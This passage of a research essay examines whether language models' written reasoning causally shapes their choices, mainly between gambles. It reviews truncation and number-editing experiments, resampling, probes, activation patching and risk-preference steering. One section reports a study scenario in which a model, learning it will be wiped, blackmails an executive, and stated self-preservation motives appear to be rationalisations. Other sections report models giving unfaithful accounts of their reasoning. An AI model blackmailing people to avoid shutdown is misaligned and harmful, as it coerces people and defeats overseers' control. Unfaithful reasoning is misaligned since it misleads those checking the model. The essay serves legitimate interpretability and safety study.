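In hint experiments, the prompt includes a suggested answer. In an ordinary decision, any answer the model favours in advance has to come from the model itself, perhaps from a habit such as the preference for sure amounts that many models showed when expected values were equal. Arcuschin and colleagues' results suggest that such habits can be enough to produce a rationalisation, but that a suggestion produces one much more reliably. The rates from hint experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often models fit calculations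 to an answer when nobody has expressed a preference.

Following a hint may also be sensible. If a user says that she has worked out the answer, her statement is some evidence for that answer. A model that adopts it without acknowledging the hint has given an incomplete explanation but may not have reasoned badly. A remark that the board is keen to launch, however, is little evidence of whether the product will succeed.

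The difference between the square root and the cosine probably does carry over. Claude ignored the suggested answer when it could calculate the square root, and worked backwards from it when it could not calculate the cosine. Models can multiply 0.40 by 100, so they have little need to fit the arithmetic in an expected-value calculation. Estimating the chance that a new product succeeds is more like the cosine, since the model has no procedure that would give it the number. Fitting is also harder to catch in such estimates. Anyone can look up a film's release date, but as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, several incompatible arguments may be defensible when a question calls for judgement.

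A researcher could use the launch example to measure the effect of the remark about the board by running the payoff-change test with and without it. If p followed the threshold only when the remark was present, the model would need to be given someone else's preference before it fitted its numbers. If p followed the threshold in both versions, the preference would be coming from the model itself.

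## Changing the numbers in the written calculation

An experimenter can test whether a written number affects a model's choice by changing the number in one step of the calculation, for example from "0.5 × 20 = 10" to "0.5 × 20 = 8". She then deletes everything after that step, because the later text would still contain the 10, and has the model continue from there. She also needs some runs with the same cut and the 10 left in place, because a model's choices vary between attempts even when the number stays the same.

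Nearly all the experiments of this kind use mathematics or exam questions, so their results apply to gambles only by analogy.

### Truncation, mistakes and paraphrase

Most later work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and interfered with its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They had another language model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then let the original model continue from the mistake. They also had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning, to see whether the exact phrasing carried information that a reader would miss.

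Rewording the reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy, so its meaning seems to have mattered more than its wording. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no better results than answering directly, which counts against the idea that extra computing time alone explains the benefit of writing it out. Inserted mistakes changed roughly 52% of answers on algebra problems, 31% on logic problems and 7% on easy science questions, averaged over the insertion points.

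One of the algebra problems resembles an expected-value calculation, because it multiplies two percentages. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The share of the population with at least four is therefore 0.24 × 30% = 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then multiplied 20% by 30% and got 6%, even though the question still contained the correct 24%. Because 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues write that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, though here 7.2% was slightly nearer. A choice between a gamble and a sure amount has even fewer options, so an edit can change the choice only if it moves the expected value past the sure amount.

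On seven of the eight sets, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers when the sums were easier or the model was larger. If gambles follow the same pattern, today's large models should depend very little on a simple written step such as "0.5 × 20 = 10".

Later researchers have made the measurements finer and the edits smaller. *LIFT* (2025) scores truncation by the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability:

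score = log P(answer | question, full reasoning) − log P(answer | question, reasoning before step i)

If a model would gamble with probability 0.95 after its full calculation and 0.60 after a shortened one, the score is log(0.95/0.60) ≈ 0.46, even though gambling is the more likely choice both times. Truncation also avoids adding an unnatural step to the text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) changed only the answer stated in a model's first step, by 1 or 10. Even an error this small could carry through the later reasoning and substantially lower the final accuracy.

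### Predicting the answer that an edit should produce

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model calculated with the edited number, since an edit might simply confuse it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, therefore worked out in advance which answer each edit should lead to. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve two kinds of problem in fixed written steps. In one, it multiplied long numbers digit by digit, writing down each carry. In the other, it looked for the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each cell, it wrote the best total so far:

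best(i, j) = max(best(i − 1, j), best(i, j − 1)) + number in cell (i, j)

The grid problem is the closer parallel to a choice between gambles, because most steps compare two calculated values and keep the larger.

The researchers replaced one number in the text with a random number of the same length, keeping the first digit if the number had more than one. They then deleted everything after it and let the model finish. In one calculation of 8,493 × 7, they changed a carried 2 to a 4, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the procedure gives with a carried 4.

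When the model multiplied two four-digit numbers, its final answer matched the prediction after 7,383 of 9,999 edits, or 74%. The rate was higher for grids. About half of the 2,616 failures in multiplication were shortcuts, in which the model didn't use the edited number because the step was easy enough to do without it. For example, when the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7,967 × 1,000, the next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently by copying 7,967. Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding up or in assembling digits into a product.

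Both success rates may overstate how much the model calculated with the edited numbers. Some of the multiplication edits changed the final result, so the model only had to repeat it. In the grids, editing a total off the best path should leave the answer unchanged, so a model that ignored the edit would also have matched the prediction.

The model had also learned one fixed procedure and usually could not solve the larger problems without writing it out. For the token gamble, the shortcuts are probably a better guide than the 74%, because halving 20 is about as easy as multiplying by 1,000.

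### Copying the last number

A model can also follow an edited number without calculating anything from it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found this with three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Liu supplied a worked solution to a school-level word problem and a marker announcing the answer, so the model only had to write the answer. The table shows how often each model answered correctly, counting only problems it had solved on its own. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

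| Worked solution supplied | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Every number wrong | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |

When the steps were correct but the final number was wrong, Qwen copied the wrong number 92% of the time and gave the correct answer only 7.6% of the time. When Liu removed the ending instead of falsifying it, Qwen's accuracy rose to 39.9%. Qwen could therefore sometimes finish the calculation from the earlier steps, but seldom did so when there was a number to copy. About three-quarters of Qwen's shortened solutions needed only one more operation, and it solved 45% of those, compared with 23% of the rest.

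The wording around the number also affected how often Qwen copied it. When Liu added a wrong answer after a correct solution, in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45", Qwen copied it 89% of the time. It copied the wrong number 45% of the time when the number appeared alone, and 21% of the time when "Note:" introduced it.

When Liu also let the models write their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in the text about 97% of the time. Even wrong answers matched it more than 90% of the time, which Liu takes as further evidence of copying. But a model that calculates an answer, writes it down and then repeats it would produce the same match, whether the answer was right or wrong.

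Larger models were more selective. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a wrong last number about 10% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B between 5% and 32% of the time, depending on the wrong number used. They may not have recalculated the answer, because in that test the correct answer was still in the text just before the wrong one, and they could have copied it. Both models depended heavily on having the correct answer somewhere in the text. Liu treats these results as preliminary because only two larger models were tested.

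Even if a model copies its answer from the last line, the calculation may still drive the answer, because the model may have worked out each line from the one before. Liu's experiments test only the final copying, not how models produce the steps when they write the calculation themselves.

### Where to edit a gamble

When a model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, its answer is the name of an option, so a written verdict such as "so the gamble is better" corresponds to Liu's last number. If an experimenter reverses the verdict and the model's choice reverses too, the model may only have copied the verdict. If she instead changes a product earlier in the calculation and lets the model continue, there is no verdict to copy yet, so the model has to use the changed number to follow the edit.

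Take the gamble from earlier that is worth slightly more than a sure 23:

0.37 × 46 + 0.28 × 19 + 0.35 × 3 = 17.02 + 5.32 + 1.05 = 23.39

Each edit in the table should lead the model to take the sure 23, provided the experimenter deletes everything that follows the edit.

| Part edited | Original text | Edited text | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.28 × 19 | 0.18 × 19 | Multiply, add, compare and choose |
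| Product | 0.28 × 19 = 5.32 | 0.28 × 19 = 4.32 | Add, compare and choose |
| Total | 23.39 | 22.39 | Compare and choose |
| Comparison | 23.39 is more than 23 | 23.39 is less than 23 | Choose |
| Verdict | so the gamble is better | so the sure 23 is better | Repeat the verdict |

A model that follows an edited product is using its written calculation at least from that point on, and its continuation should show the new total of 22.39. If it chooses the sure 23 but still writes a total of 23.39, something other than the edited number must have changed its choice.

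If the model ignores the edited product, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have chosen the gamble beforehand, or it may have multiplied 0.28 by 19 again and got 5.32. Using a different gamble could separate these possibilities, as could changing the numbers in both the prompt and the written calculation. We also don't know how readily models copy verdicts, because Liu tested only numbers as wrong endings.

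### Adding the facts of a bet one at a time

One small experiment did use bets. In *Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, an undated post on a personal blog, Kosti offered models two bets on one roll of a many-sided die. Bet A paid $50 if the die landed on a prime number, and Bet B paid a variable amount if it did not. In the prompt, Kosti told the model to maximise its expected winnings and to reply with only the letter of the bet it chose.

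Kosti varied bet B's payoff until the model switched from one bet to the other. With 1,024 sides, 172 of the numbers are prime, so the bets are equal when

(172/1,024) × 50 = (852/1,024) × payoff of B

which gives a payoff of about $10.09. Without any written reasoning, the models switched at various wrong payoffs. In an earlier post, Kosti had found that they all switched at the right one when allowed to reason.

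Kosti then added information to the prompt one piece at a time and remeasured the switching point after each addition. The additions were, in order, the probability of winning bet A, the probability of winning bet B, the expected value of A, the expected value of B, a reminder to compare the two expected values, and the difference between them with a statement of which bet was better. For most models, the switching point jumped to the correct value once the prompt contained both expected values.

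When the jump happened, the prompt did not yet name the better bet, so the models had no verdict to copy and must have compared the two values. This suggests that models can have more trouble calculating expected values than comparing them, as does Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour when the prompt included expected values.

Two LFM models reached the correct switching point earlier than the rest with the 1,024-sided die, but one of them, LFM-7B, behaved much like the other models with the 653-sided die. Kosti ran each model only three times per condition and warns against drawing firm conclusions about how much the results vary.

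Every fact was also true and came from the prompt, not the model's own writing. The experiment shows that models can act on expected values they are shown, but not that they act on the ones they write. A false fact would be a stronger test. If the stated expected value of B were always 20% too low, a model that relied on it would switch at about $12.62 instead of $10.09.

### Text the model would not have written

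The main objection to all these edits is that they insert text few models would write themselves, such as "0.5 × 20 = 8". A model's response to that line may show how it handles an odd mistake and reveal little about how it uses its own correct calculations.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into chains of thought. Some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, called the error a typo and recalculated, while others carried on despite the contradiction. One changed its approach as if it had detected a problem but never mentioned the error.

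Models seem to be poor at reporting edits to their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models detected changes with very modest accuracy and had trouble identifying what had changed. They did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. The usual method is to ask models whether they noticed an edit, but the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) gives a reason to distrust their answers, because models tend to say yes. The benchmark instead records their unprompted reactions, though to altered answers rather than altered reasoning.

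Poor detection only partly answers the objection, because a model can respond to an error without being able to report it. The model in *Fragile Thoughts* that changed its approach without naming the error may be an example. Researchers can make edits less conspicuous. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, has a language model write wrong steps in the style of the preceding ones. But matching the style doesn't correct a wrong product, so the model could still respond to the error.

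### Resampling the model's own text

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) change a model's reasoning with sentences that the model itself produces. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, have it write the next sentence many times, and keep a version with the meaning they want. The model then continues from there. They call this an on-policy intervention, and they call inserting text from elsewhere off-policy.

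Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in a fictional scenario that earlier researchers had designed to elicit blackmail from models. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to wipe the model is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning on other attempts. These insertions had little effect on how often the model blackmailed the executive. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

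The immediate effects differed less. The model carried on as if nothing had happened after 11% of the resampled sentences, compared with 25% to 28% of the others, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of the others. Macar and colleagues conclude that off-policy edits can understate how much written reasoning affects a decision. Part of the difference may come from content, though, because a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could fit anywhere, while a sentence the model writes for that exact point may raise a more specific doubt.

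The local pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. If so, the objection to edited text is weaker when the edit changes a product in an expected-value calculation than when it changes a surrounding consideration, such as whether a pension fund can afford a loss.

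Resampling also deals with a problem that affects deletions. If an experimenter deletes "0.5 × 20 = 10", the model may simply write it again in the next line, and the deletion will appear to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content stays out of the text. They count the number of attempts this takes, which they call resilience, and only then measure the effect on the outcome. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without the content:

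D = Σ P(outcome | content absent) × log [P(outcome | content absent) / P(outcome | content present)]

D is zero when removing the content makes no difference. Suppose a model gambles 90% of the time with a certain sentence in its text and 60% of the time without it. Then D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four attempts and had scores of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, scores of this size would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences had larger effects. The stated motive therefore looks more like a rationalisation than a cause, although the researchers warn that a motive could still operate inside the network without depending on those sentences.

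In another of their experiments, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the preceding text had already determined the answer. Reversing such a sentence by hand might still reverse the decision, through the kind of copying that Liu found. So a written verdict can have a large effect when an experimenter changes it, even if it has almost none when the model writes it normally.

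A single edit can also fail to reveal influence that is spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had biased and pasted increasingly long portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. If a model's caution about a gamble builds up in the same way, editing one product may not change its choice, even though the text as a whole affects it.

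### Resampling an estimated probability

Resampling suits calculations in which the model has to estimate a probability. It is of little use when the prompt supplies all the odds and payoffs, because a capable model will write "0.5 × 20 = 10" nearly every time. In the product launch with a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, an experimenter could stop the model just before it states the chance of success, p, and have it continue a few hundred times. If the estimates of p range from 0.25 to 0.45, a model that acts on its estimate should recommend launching when p is above the threshold of one in three and advise against it when p is below.

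The text before p is identical in every run, so p differs only because tokens are sampled at random. If the recommendation changes with p, then writing a different number led to a different decision. Smolin and Wilder's experiments could not show such an effect.

The method fails if the model never writes an estimate below one in three, as might happen if it is already inclined to launch and picks p to justify that. The experimenter would then have to insert a lower number, and the model might treat it as text it did not write. A p of 0.30 is at least a plausible estimate, whereas the claim that half of 20 is 8 is an arithmetic error. The method also takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail scenario, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

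## Arithmetic in the text and arithmetic inside the model

A model can get a sum right and still describe wrongly how it did so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59. The same researchers traced the model working backwards to a cosine.

### One sum and two procedures

The method taught in schools works from right to left. Six and nine make 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The attribution graph showed something different, with two paths running at the same time:

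- One path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two paths together determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data and learns to do arithmetic by a different process, so its explanations need not match its calculations.

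Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the example shows that a model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong. It leaves open whether working written before an answer affects that answer.

The mismatch also matters less for an expected-value calculation than it might seem. Barez and colleagues allow a lenient reading of completeness, under which the text can leave out how the network got from "0.5 × 20" to 10.

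The same features are also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a journal citation, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36. If volume 1 came out in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model answered 27, and the graph contained features for the unwritten 9. These features pushed the model towards writing "9" unless other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come. A model could in principle use the product in a gamble the same way, without writing it.

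Other accounts of internal arithmetic are similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes a model that adds by finding several remainders in parallel. For example, dividing 6 and 8 by 5 leaves remainders of 1 and 3. These add up to 4, which is also the remainder when 14 is divided by 5. The last-digit path in Claude fits this description, since the last digit of a whole number is its remainder after division by 10.

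Researchers cannot yet routinely check a long written calculation this way. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same work.

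### A carry that a probe can read

If a model adds without carrying, a researcher who looks inside it for a carry may find something that only resembles one. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton tested this on three versions of Olmo-3-7B that its developers had published, each from a successive stage of training. The first had learned from example responses, the second also from preferences between responses, and the third also from rewards for answers that a program could verify.

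Dalton gave the models two-, four- and six-digit numbers to add. Addition suits this purpose because the intermediate values are known. In 36 + 59, the carry into the tens column is 1. If someone could change only that carry to 0 inside the model, the tens digit would become 3 + 5 = 8 and the model should answer 85.

| | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Carry read by a probe at the end of the prompt | 71% | 74% |
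| Carry read by a probe two-thirds of the way through the reasoning | 57% | 61% |
| Predicted answer after swapping the carry | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time, so the carry was readable at the end of the prompt but barely readable, if at all, during the reasoning. For the last row, Dalton used a method that learns which part of the activations to exchange between two problems with opposite carries. It succeeded in one of 64 test pairs after the first stage of training and in eight after the final stage, even though it exchanged about half of the activations. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them along random directions. Replacing all the activations over the eight text tokens before the relevant step never produced the predicted answer.

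The method was a reasonable choice because it is a version of distributed alignment search, which did best when *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating a variable inside a language model. But Dalton tried only some layers and positions, and the model may spread the carry over many of them. Or the model may have no separate carry to exchange. The digits of a sum determine its carries, so a probe could recover a carry from traces of the digits, even in a model that adds by rough size and last digit, as Claude did. Dalton's results do not favour any of these explanations.

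### Written reasoning that overrides a correct answer

The effects of the written reasoning were much easier to demonstrate. Dalton gave each version of the model the reasoning written by the other versions and had it answer. Reasoning from the final stage led to more correct answers than reasoning from earlier stages, whichever version received it. On one set of 100 sums, the first-stage model was right 89% of the time after its own reasoning and 96% after the final-stage model's. The final-stage model was right 91% of the time after the first-stage model's reasoning and 95% after its own.

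Even the best reasoning seems to have slightly reduced accuracy on the same 100 sums, which had only two or four digits. The models were right 99% and 98% of the time when they answered those sums directly. On a broader set that included six-digit sums, the final-stage model's accuracy rose from 87% to 93% when it reasoned, counting only the sums for which it finished its reply both with and without reasoning.

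Wrong reasoning in the text overrode correct answers that the models could produce without it. In ten of the 100 sums, the first-stage model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, although both models got the sum right without reasoning. When Dalton supplied this wrong reasoning to the models, the first-stage model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final-stage model seven times. Some of these answers could have been copied from the final number in the text, an effect that Liu found. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the text, checked against it or took the answer from it.

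In another experiment, Dalton prevented the model from attending to chosen statements in the reasoning while it wrote the rest. Hiding only the statement that used a carry (such as "2 + 4 + 1") changed the corresponding digit of the answer about as often as hiding a random statement did. Hiding both that statement and the one before it, which worked out the carry, disrupted the final-stage model more than hiding two random statements. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement. With both hidden, it also got other digits wrong and sometimes failed to finish, so the missing carry may not account for the whole effect.

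A calculation for the token gamble has the same redundancy, because the 10 appears in both "0.5 × 20 = 10" and "10 is more than 9".

Dalton also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. The models could often answer correctly before the reasoning began, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton warns against concluding that the models had lost the answer, since a model interrupted in the middle of a sum may give whatever partial result it has just written. Cutting off an expected-value calculation after the first product could mislead an experimenter in the same way, if the model treats that product as the total.

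In this model, the text can demonstrably affect the answer, but no such effect has been shown for the internal carry. This may be partly because experimenters can see where the text mentions a carry and change or hide it, whereas they first have to find the internal carry, if it exists. The failure to control the internal carry is therefore weak evidence that the network's own arithmetic has little effect on the answer. The ten wrong sums are stronger evidence about the text, and they suggest that a wrong expected value in a written calculation could override a sound judgement the model would have made without writing.

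### Intermediate values that nobody wrote

The obvious way to find out whether a model has computed an expected value without writing it down is to train a probe to read that value. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, gives several reasons to distrust the result. Although the reasons come from word problems rather than gambles, they concern what probes can show about any intermediate value.

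In one of the problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer is 30 + 30 − 13 = 47, and the intermediate value is 60. But 60 is also 47 + 13, so if the activations contain the answer and the number of stickers used, a probe can recover 60 by adding them, even if the model never computed it on the way to the answer. In general, when the answer is a + b − c, the intermediate value a + b equals the answer plus c, and no probe can distinguish the two.

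Expected values have the same problem. In the token gamble, the EV margin is 0.5 × 20 − 9 = 1, so the gamble's expected value of 10 equals the margin plus the sure amount of 9. A probe that decodes "10" after the model already represents the margin may only be adding the 9 back.

Merin looked for the intermediate value in Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers up to four times. In some problems a friend gave Maya stickers, and in others a friend took them, with the numbers unchanged. The activations just before the last digit of the answer reflected a + b or a − b as the wording required, so they held more than a mixture of the inputs. However, this effect accounted for less than 1% of the variation left after Merin removed the inputs and the answer. Swapping the part of the activations that represented a + b changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3%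 for a random part and 91% for the part that represented the answer itself. Merin considers it unresolved whether the model uses the intermediate value.

A probe may also be reading the numbers in the question. Merin made ten versions of the same problem that differed in a single digit, and compared the activations at the end of the prompt. Every word or number that Merin varied left a trace in those activations, including a colour in an irrelevant sentence about park benches. For a gamble, a probe might be able to calculate the expected value of 10 by itself from traces of the 50% and the 20.

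Failed probes are also hard to interpret, because a model can contain information that an ordinary probe barely detects. By comparing the ten versions of the prompt with one another, Merin could identify the changed digit at least 79% of the time on average in each of four models. An ordinary probe, which is applied to one prompt at a time, identified it only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

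### Readable in one place, used in another

Models sometimes use a value they never write. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The sentence doesn't name the country, so the model has to supply it. Merin then swapped the part of the activations that represented the country, where the model read the city's name, and the model gave the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

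A probe could still read the country at the end of the sentence at least 92% of the time from the 12th layer on. Swapping the country there had no effect, and neither did swapping all the activations at that token, up to the 20th layer. The model had evidently already used the country by then and made no further use of the remaining copy, but the probe results did not show this.

Arithmetic turned out differently. Merin was testing a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that models work out intermediate results while they write their reasoning, not before. The problems had two steps, and Qwen2.5-7B had to answer them directly. Here are two problems of this kind:

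- b = 2 + 1 and a = 4 + b, so a is 7.
- b = 4 + 1 and a = 2 + b, so a is again 7.

Suppose the model solves the first problem by working out that b is 3 and storing the 3. If an experimenter replaces the activations that store the 3 with those that store the 5 in the second problem, the model should answer 4 + 5 = 9. That answer is wrong for both problems, so it would be hard to explain otherwise.

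Merin replaced all activations in every layer at the five text tokens between the equation for b and the point where the model answers. The model then gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the activations at the digit that differed between the two problems (2 and 4 here), the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90%. Qwen therefore seems to have gone back to the original digits instead of storing b as a separate result. It combined them late, since they stopped affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28. A probe could still read b at the end of the prompt 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value.

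However, when the paired problems had different answers, the same replacement gave the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, so the model may carry something that contributes weakly to the answer. The work also covers only one model and single-digit sums. For problems that the model solved with written reasoning, Merin's tests could not show whether it already held b before it began to write.

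If gambles work like these sums, a model that answers without writing may never compute the token gamble's expected value of 10 as a separate number. It could go from the 50%, the 20 and the 9 to a choice in one late step. Writing "0.5 × 20 = 10" would then introduce the 10 rather than report an internal one, and the model might or might not go on to use it.

### Moving activations out of the reasoning

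Another way to find out what written reasoning adds is to give a model the activations from the reasoning without the words. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve school-level word problems with written reasoning. They then gave the models the same problems with an instruction to state only the answer, and replaced the activations at the last text token of this prompt with those from one text token of the reasoning. They repeated this for each text token of the reasoning, in about half of the layers.

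At least one of these replacements led to the correct answer for 99.5% of problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen, often even when the original reasoning had reached a wrong answer. But each problem allowed a very large number of attempts, which makes these figures less conclusive. A typical replacement succeeded about 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the depth of the layer. Without replacement, the models answered correctly 8.7% and 19.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random ones of the same size, about a fifth of the successes remained.

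Many of the models ignored the instruction and wrote out their steps afterwards, which raises a further doubt. Llama's replies were correct 62.5% of the time when they contained full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when they gave only an answer. The second figure is hardly higher than without a replacement. Activations from verbs worked better than activations from numbers, and those from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%).

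Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that helps to solve the problem, concentrated early in the reasoning and in its ordinary words. But activations from the start of the reasoning may simply switch the model into reasoning, after which it solves the problem in writing as usual. This would explain much of the result, including why early text tokens work best, although the model has calculated little by then, and why numbers such as intermediate results help less than verbs. Testing activations from reasoning about a different problem would help to decide between the two explanations, since they could switch the model into reasoning but would contain nothing about the problem being solved.

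If the switch is the main effect, the experiment supports the view that these models need the written steps. The benefit of reasoning did not transfer well to answers given without written steps, and it returned when the models wrote the steps out.

### Risk preferences inside a model

A model that chooses between gambles without writing must represent something about them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, looked for it in Gemma-2-9B, starting from the model's own choices. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model chose between two gambles, the researchers kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a new one, and they repeated this for 3,000 choices. They assumed that a new gamble z′ beats the current gamble z with probability

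π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how strongly the model favours each gamble. A gamble with twice the π of its rival should therefore win two times in three. Favoured gambles survive longer, so the share of the sequence that each kind of gamble takes up gives an estimate of π.

The researchers then asked the model how attractive various gambles were, recorded its activations, and fitted a weighted sum of the activations that predicted π. The weights gave them a direction for steering. They tested it on four choices:

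| Risky option | Sure option | Expected values (risky, sure) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | 3,200, 3,000 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | 5, 5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −3,200, −3,000 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −5, −5 |

Steering in the positive direction made the model more likely to take the risky option, and steering in the negative direction made it less likely. A direction built by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect. The experimenters read the choices from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B, so the model wrote no calculation before choosing.

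In a slot-machine experiment with Gemma-2-9B, Lee and colleagues found that steering along the direction that best predicted the model's bets did not change them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used the same model and found that steering along a direction fitted to predict its preferences did change its choices. These results are compatible because the first study predicted bets in an ongoing game, while the second predicted preferences between gambles with stated odds.

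The steering direction seems to affect the model's attitude to risk and is probably not an internal expected value. The researchers fitted it to the model's preference for each gamble, which depends on both expected value and attitude to risk. If the direction represented higher expected value, adding it at every text token should have raised the value of both options about equally, and it would be hard to explain why the risky one gained. The direction worked best in the 39th layer, near the end of the network, so it may act on the choice more than on the valuation behind it.

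Like the emotional steering by Tak and colleagues, this steering shifted choices without changing any probability or payoff. The experiment measured only immediate answers, so it did not test whether the steering would still work after the model had written out the expected values.

### Whether there is an internal expected value

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained a very small model, with about 10 million parameters, almost entirely on expected-value arithmetic. The training data consisted of a million equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with probabilities and payoffs distributed as they are in everyday life. The researchers then froze the model, gave it the gambles from two large experiments with people, and used its activations to predict what share of people chose each option. The activations accounted for 70.8% of the variation in one experiment and 65.5% in the other, compared with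 21.0% and 28.4% for the same network without any training.

Correct arithmetic contributed to this. When half of the equations in the training data had the wrong sign on the answer, the figures fell to 61.4% and 33.8%. Learning to calculate expected values therefore gave the model activations that contained much of the information needed to predict people's choices. But the small model never made a choice itself. The researchers supplied the link between its activations and a decision, so the work shows that arithmetic training can make this information available, but not whether a large model uses it when it chooses.

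None of these studies tried to read a gamble's expected value from a model's activations and then change it. Such an experiment would have to meet the standard that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues apply to other variables. Changing the part of the activations thought to hold the expected value should affect the model's choice in the same way as changing the expected value itself.

Merin's warnings make the choice of gambles important. Suppose the model must choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure 6. The gamble is worth 10, so a model that follows expected value should take it. The experimenter then inserts activations from a second gamble, a 40% chance of 14, which is worth 5.6. If those activations contain an expected value and the model uses it, the model should now take the sure 6. If they contain only the new probability, the gamble becomes worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, and if they contain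 only the new prize, it becomes worth 0.5 × 14 = 7, so the model should still gamble in both cases. Taking the sure 6 would therefore be evidence that the model didn't copy just one of the numbers, but it could still have copied both, which would produce the same choice.

A change of wording, like the one in the sticker problems, would help test that remaining possibility. A 30% chance of winning 20 tokens is worth 6 tokens, and a 30% chance of missing out on 20 tokens is worth 14, although both prompts contain the same numbers. Activations that held only copies of those numbers would be much the same for both prompts, while an internal expected value would have to differ.

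## A test for expected-value reasoning

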